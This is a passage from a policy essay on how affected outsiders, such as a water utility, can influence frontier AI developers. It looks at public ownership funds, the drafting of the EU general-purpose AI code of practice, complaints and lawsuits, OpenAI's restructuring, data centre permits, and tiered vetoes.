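But cooperatives serve their members. The Associated Press let member newspapers obstruct local competitors' applications to join until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1945. A frontier developer owned by its business customers might also neglect people who aren't customers. Utilities and hospitals also couldn't raise anything close to the roughly $117 billion that Zinner reports Anthropic expected to keep from its offering and the private share sale alongside it. They could more realistically share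 a smaller service that uses existing models to find flaws in their software. That would make the pumps safer but give the members no say over the next frontier model.

### Would a public owner want to slow down?

A fund that paid every American would give them all a reason to want AI companies to grow. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent a year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Since companies pay the same dividend on every share in a class, they would have to distribute about $700 billion a year for the fund's half to reach $350 billion, and Congress would be under pressure to help them earn it.

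*First, Do No Harm* (2026), published by Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign, cites the Norwegian energy company Equinor as a precedent for public control of AI. The state owns two-thirds of Equinor, and Norway has continued to license new oil exploration while promising to cut its own emissions.

For an individual citizen, though, the incentive is weak. If a six-month delay cut the value of the AI companies by a tenth, a $1,000 payment would fall by about $100, while a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion. Most people could reasonably accept losing $100 for a lower chance of catastrophe. The loss would matter more to the government, which would have $35 billion less for payments, health care and housing.

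Owning half of every company would also give the fund less reason than the companies' founders to want a race. If OpenAI took a customer from Anthropic, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) estimated that overlapping ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, although other economists dispute the result. American Action Forum warns that common ownership under Sanders's bill could mean higher prices and fewer new products. For anyone who thinks the companies are moving too fast, weaker competition might be the bill's most useful effect, though it wouldn't restrain Chinese developers, in which the fund would own nothing.

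### Who would direct the public's votes?

American Action Forum worries most that officials would use the votes for political ends, such as rewarding friendly companies with contracts or keeping out new competitors. The government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, doubts that it could stay neutral if it also owned them. Officials might hesitate to fine a developer for a safety violation if the fine would reduce the fund's income.

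The bill includes some protections, such as requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and allowing the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove members of several commissions with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. A president who could replace the commissioners at will would have a large say over the leadership of all the big AI companies, and therefore over the values in their model constitutions. That would be a greater concentration of power than the one Sanders wants to break up.

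Norway avoids much of this risk with its oil fund, which is separate from its stake in Equinor. The fund invests abroad and generally may not hold more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares. A similar American fund could hold non-voting shares to receive profits and leave safety to a regulator or to golden shares with narrow vetoes. Schena (2026) points out that such a fund involves many hard choices. Whether to give it votes may be the most important one, since the public doesn't need to receive profits and cast votes through the same body.

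### Investors who don't need votes

Formal control can fail even when nobody changes the rules, as Altman's return to OpenAI showed. *Shared Code* mentions Etsy, the online craft marketplace, which investors pressured into giving up its plan to become a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's suppliers have influence of this kind, even though its strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing and has agreed to provide another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and owns about $1 billion of the stock. If the trust's directors wanted to halt training for six months, they would have to consider whether these companies would keep supplying equipment and credit on the same terms.

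Sanders's commissioners would inherit those contracts along with the shares. They could replace every director at a developer and still have to pay for computing power it had ordered years in advance. They could afford a long pause only if suppliers accepted later payment or Congress covered the cost.

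## How can the law let affected people in?

The water utility's manager can already put pressure on an AI company under existing law, which lets outsiders comment on rules, file complaints, sue and object to building projects. But legislators created most of these routes for other purposes, so they often affect a developer's money, legal form or premises more than its decisions about models.

| Route | Who may use it | When | What it can compel |
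|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a proposed US federal rule | Anyone | After an agency publishes a draft | An answer to significant points |
| Seat on an advisory or standards body | People whom officials or member organisations choose | During drafting | Usually nothing, though some members of standards bodies vote |
| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Anyone, but only businesses that build on a model for most rules about models | After a suspected violation | An official look at the complaint |
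| Lawsuit | Someone whose legal rights the company has infringed | Mostly after the harm | Compensation, and sometimes a change in conduct |
| Supervision of charities | A state attorney general, whom anyone may petition | When a nonprofit restructures or neglects its mission | Conditions that a court can enforce |
| Local permit | Residents may speak, and officials decide | Before construction | Changes to a building, or a refusal |

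### Comments and committees

A US federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule must normally publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. If it ignores a serious point, a court can strike the rule down. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against a car safety regulator that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without explaining why it hadn't kept the airbag part. A court can make an agency reconsider, but it can't make the agency agree with a commenter.

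People have this right to comment only when an agency proposes a rule. They had no such right on the White House accord, which is a voluntary agreement, or on the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedure. Some officials ask for comments anyway. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions on their draft report for California. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, so at most a quarter came from anyone else.

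Members of advisory bodies can take part earlier. The AI Act sets up a forum of companies, civil society groups and academics, but the European Commission chooses its members and can disregard their opinions. Standards bodies matter more, because a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have obeyed the law. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that industry has long dominated these bodies and that newcomers have to learn procedures that favour established members.

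### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The AI Act sets out a frontier developer's duties in general terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary but gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the act. The act didn't give everyone an equal role in drafting the code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the relevant article, under which officials may invite developers "to participate", while civil society and others "may support the process".

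Thirteen independent experts, in four working groups, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts nearly 1,000 participants at the opening session in September 2024, while *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) counts nearly 1,400 in the first round. Industry made up only about 20 per cent of participants, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, and Google complained that other groups heavily outweighed model developers.

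But developers had much better access. They met the lead drafters in their own workshops, which the Commission justified by pointing out that the code was mainly for them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that other participants submitted written questions in advance and voted on them, and officials usually considered the top ten. During meetings, these participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. A writers' representative who couldn't get a full list of participants wrote down the names on her screen to look for allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then to expect only minor changes.

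The biggest dispute was over what developers had to check. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that checking for the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional, and the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. The same draft replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups, objected that checks for child sexual abuse material had also become voluntary. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former lawmakers wrote a similar letter about risks to elections. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

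The final code, published in July 2025, reversed some of this. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that firm commitments replaced "best efforts" in the copyright chapter. The code also made outside evaluation mandatory for the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Civil society and the companies sometimes agreed. According to COMMUNIA (2025), a group that defends the public domain, both had criticised an early proposal that would in effect have required filters on AI output, and the drafters dropped it.

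Five members of the European Parliament still protested about late deletions. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they asked why the Commission hadn't consulted Parliament when most developers had reportedly seen the full final text. One of them, Brando Benifei, also said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

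Lobbying probably weakened the third draft, although the drafters may have had their own reasons for the changes. The protests then probably strengthened the final version. Companies had another advantage because they could threaten to withhold signatures that the Commission wanted. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue, however, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could have approved the code as the official measure of compliance without anyone's signature. Meta refused to sign, while Google signed and said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the text had moved closer to Europe's economic goals.

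A European water utility gained something from the code even if it never attended a meeting, because signatories must assess whether their most capable models could help people carry out cyberattacks. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they meet such duties.

### Who may complain, and who may sue?

Suppose the utility is in Belgium, and its manager suspects that a developer skipped those hacking tests. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it doesn't accept complaints about violations of the articles that contain most of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does accept such complaints, but only from businesses that have built an AI system on the model. A start-up that sells a chatbot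 based on the model could therefore complain about the missing tests, but the utility could not, even though the model might disable its pumps.

If the manager thought the Commission itself had behaved badly, she could instead complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. After a complaint from a member of Parliament, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry this year into whether the code wrongly excuses some developers from recording their energy use (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Euronews (2025) reported that campaigners had earlier complained that consultants who helped with the drafting had conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes, but can't give orders to it or to a developer.

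Courts can let affected people in if they have a legal right to enforce. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded their work from pirate libraries, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors could sue because they owned the copyright, whether or not they were customers or shareholders. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors won money but no say in how Anthropic trains its models. A translator whose customers switch to a model has no comparable right to enforce.

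The utility could sue after an attack on its pumps, though it might struggle to prove the developer was to blame. Suing before an attack is harder because, as Cohen and Suzor explain, some courts require a concrete injury, which rules out many claims about future dangers. Low expected damages also discourage lawyers from taking new kinds of cases.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Outsiders had more success against OpenAI in 2025 because it had begun as a charity. In December 2024, the company proposed turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that controlled it would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

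State attorneys general supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented all of humanity, though only Delaware voters elected her. She began her review of OpenAI in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own.

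Two groups of campaigners pressed the attorneys general to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups, wanted Bonta to protect the charity's assets. Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, focused on keeping the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that a petition against its plans got the facts wrong. By then it had changed course, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control.

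In October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised plan, on conditions. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept its power to halt a release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several less familiar conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
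- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards its mission.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission, and must pay for experts to help the attorney general review the change.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

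Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final restructuring a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit's stake rose from a reported $30 billion to about $130 billion, but the nonprofit lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area) and its claim to all profits above a cap. It will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. Other shareholders can now dismiss some directors by a two-thirds vote.

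Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That criticism was fair in 2025, but later testimony that the safety committee had delayed releases weakens it.

It is hard to say how much the campaigners achieved. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two attorneys general with prompting OpenAI's change of plan, and Jennings's review began before most of the campaigning. Still, the campaigners gave elected officials public support and detailed legal arguments for a long fight with a powerful company.

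The campaigners can't enforce the agreement themselves. If OpenAI's safety committee ignored a danger to water systems, the utility's manager could ask Bonta's office to intervene, but she couldn't make it do so. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued instead. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to stop the restructuring while his case continued, and after the October agreement his lawyer promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general had this much leverage only because a charity controlled OpenAI. They would have far less over Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company.

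### What a data centre permit can stop

Local government offers residents something closer to a veto. AI companies need land, power and often water for data centres, and local officials can refuse some of these. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent.

In the summer of 2025, the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted Tucson, Arizona, to annex 290 acres of desert for Project Blue, a large data centre. The county had already agreed to sell and rezone the land, but the project needed the city's water. Residents filled public meetings to object to the project's demands for water and electricity, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexation. Beale then pursued the project outside the city with a design that cooled the computers with air,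 so the residents had saved a good deal of water but hadn't stopped the data centre.

A refusal may not last, either. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre that OpenAI later announced as part of its Stargate building program. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Within weeks the township settled, allowing the data centre to go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for local fire services, farmland and community projects.

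These powers cover what a building does to its neighbours. A town can limit the building's noise, height or water supply, but it has no authority over which model the computers train, what values the model follows or when the company releases it. American courts generally expect permit conditions to relate to the effects of the development. A council therefore couldn't simply demand eight weeks' warning of a dangerous model in return for planning permission, and the company can also build elsewhere.

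Many local refusals could still slow the field by making computing power scarcer. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data center projects in the second quarter of 2025, though it counted far more projects delayed than blocked. Local opposition is a crude way to slow AI development because it affects cautious developers as much as reckless ones, and residents who object to noise may have no view on AI safety.

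In this case, though, a water utility has something that an AI company needs. A voluntary agreement can go further than a permit, so a town with an attractive site could ask the developer to test the utility's control software before each major release. The contract would give the manager her early warning, at least for as long as the company wanted the site.

### A right to challenge decisions

Most of these routes let people speak before a decision or seek compensation after a disaster. Cohen and Suzor argue that people also need a way to challenge a developer's decisions, because nobody can settle in advance what the public interest requires. A hospital that wants a model early and a utility that wants more time can both claim to defend the public interest. A developer that consults the public still has to choose between their demands, and may describe its choice as a consensus.

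In a consultation, a majority may overlook a harm that falls on a few people, and a company may leave awkward questions off the agenda. A right of challenge might correct both failures. New uses of a general-purpose model also appear after its release, so even a fair consultation can soon be out of date. Cohen and Suzor's argument, like Pettit's about domination, applies even to a developer with good intentions.

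They set out three conditions for an effective challenge. People must be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or money to contest a decision alone. Power must be divided among several bodies that can check one another. Challengers also need information from sources other than the company. For example, an association of utilities might appeal against a developer's finding that its model had no exceptional hacking ability. An independent panel would read the test results and could order the developer to repeat a test or reconsider its finding.

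Cohen and Suzor use Australia's "robodebt" scandal to show why several channels are better than one. The government used an automated system to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people didn't owe. Exposing the scheme's errors and illegality took individual complaints, press coverage, class actions and several official inquiries. But the process took years, a serious weakness when a developer plans to release a model in six weeks.

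Opponents could also use repeated appeals to block the release of a useful model. A short deadline and a rule against raising the same point twice would limit this. So would letting the release go ahead during an appeal unless the alleged harm was grave and irreversible. A panel also needs a standard to apply. Cohen and Suzor accept that courts can't do much until the law sets limits on AI, so they want affected groups to help write those limits as well as enforce them.

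### More risk, more power

If everyone could challenge every decision, developers would spend much of their time answering trivial objections. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving people more power as the risk rises. Low-risk uses of AI would need only public comments and hearings. Medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, affected communities and other groups would share formal authority with the developer, including vetoes and a right of appeal.

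This resembles the principle that people should have power in proportion to their stake. The proposal is mainly about risks to democracy, such as automated political advertising, but the same scale would suit the utility. Its manager could comment on an ordinary chatbot update, while an association of utilities could block a model able to take over their pumps.

One difficulty is that the same model may write birthday poems and break into computers, so someone has to rate either the model as a whole or each of its abilities. A developer that does its own rating can avoid a veto by calling the risk medium. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also admit they have no clear method for deciding who legitimately represents a community.

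Vetoes also add up quickly. The proposal draws on seven kinds of participants, from technical specialists to affected communities. Suppose each had its own veto and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any given release, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would block it is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

so about half of all releases would fail, even though each group approved 90 per cent of them. If a veto needed the support of two groups, the figure would fall to about 15 per cent. But that would weaken the protection for the utilities, which might be the only people in danger. A better rule might let one group delay a release for a fixed time, and require a second group or an independent panel to extend the delay.

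The timetable is also slow. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would begin with local pilot projects and wait two years before making oversight compulsory for some high-risk uses.

### Do organised interests win anyway?

Open procedures favour groups with the money and staff to use them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, while some civil society groups had one or two people to follow the entire code of practice. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on 40 US federal rules. Businesses submitted more than half of the comments and public interest groups about 6 per cent, and agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted.

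The volume of comments can be faked, too. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations were fake, and that the broadband industry had paid for millions of them. Citizens' groups can also crowd out other people. Cohen and Suzor cite Yu-Shan Tseng's finding that well-connected groups learned to exploit the rules of online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan.

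The objection is right about who benefits most from open processes, but closing them wouldn't help, because companies would still meet officials in private. In the European case, developers benefited most from the parts closed to others. The Commission could have cheaply removed much of that advantage by sending every draft to all participants at the same time, publishing minutes of the developers' workshops and giving civil society its own workshops from the start.

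Money is harder to equalise, but California has a method. When an electricity company asks the state's utilities commission for a price increase, groups representing customers can take part in the case. If a group contributes substantially to the decision, the commission can order the company to pay the group's reasonable costs. An AI regulator could do the same, so that an association of small water utilities could hire a security specialist to examine a developer's tests and claim the cost from the developer.
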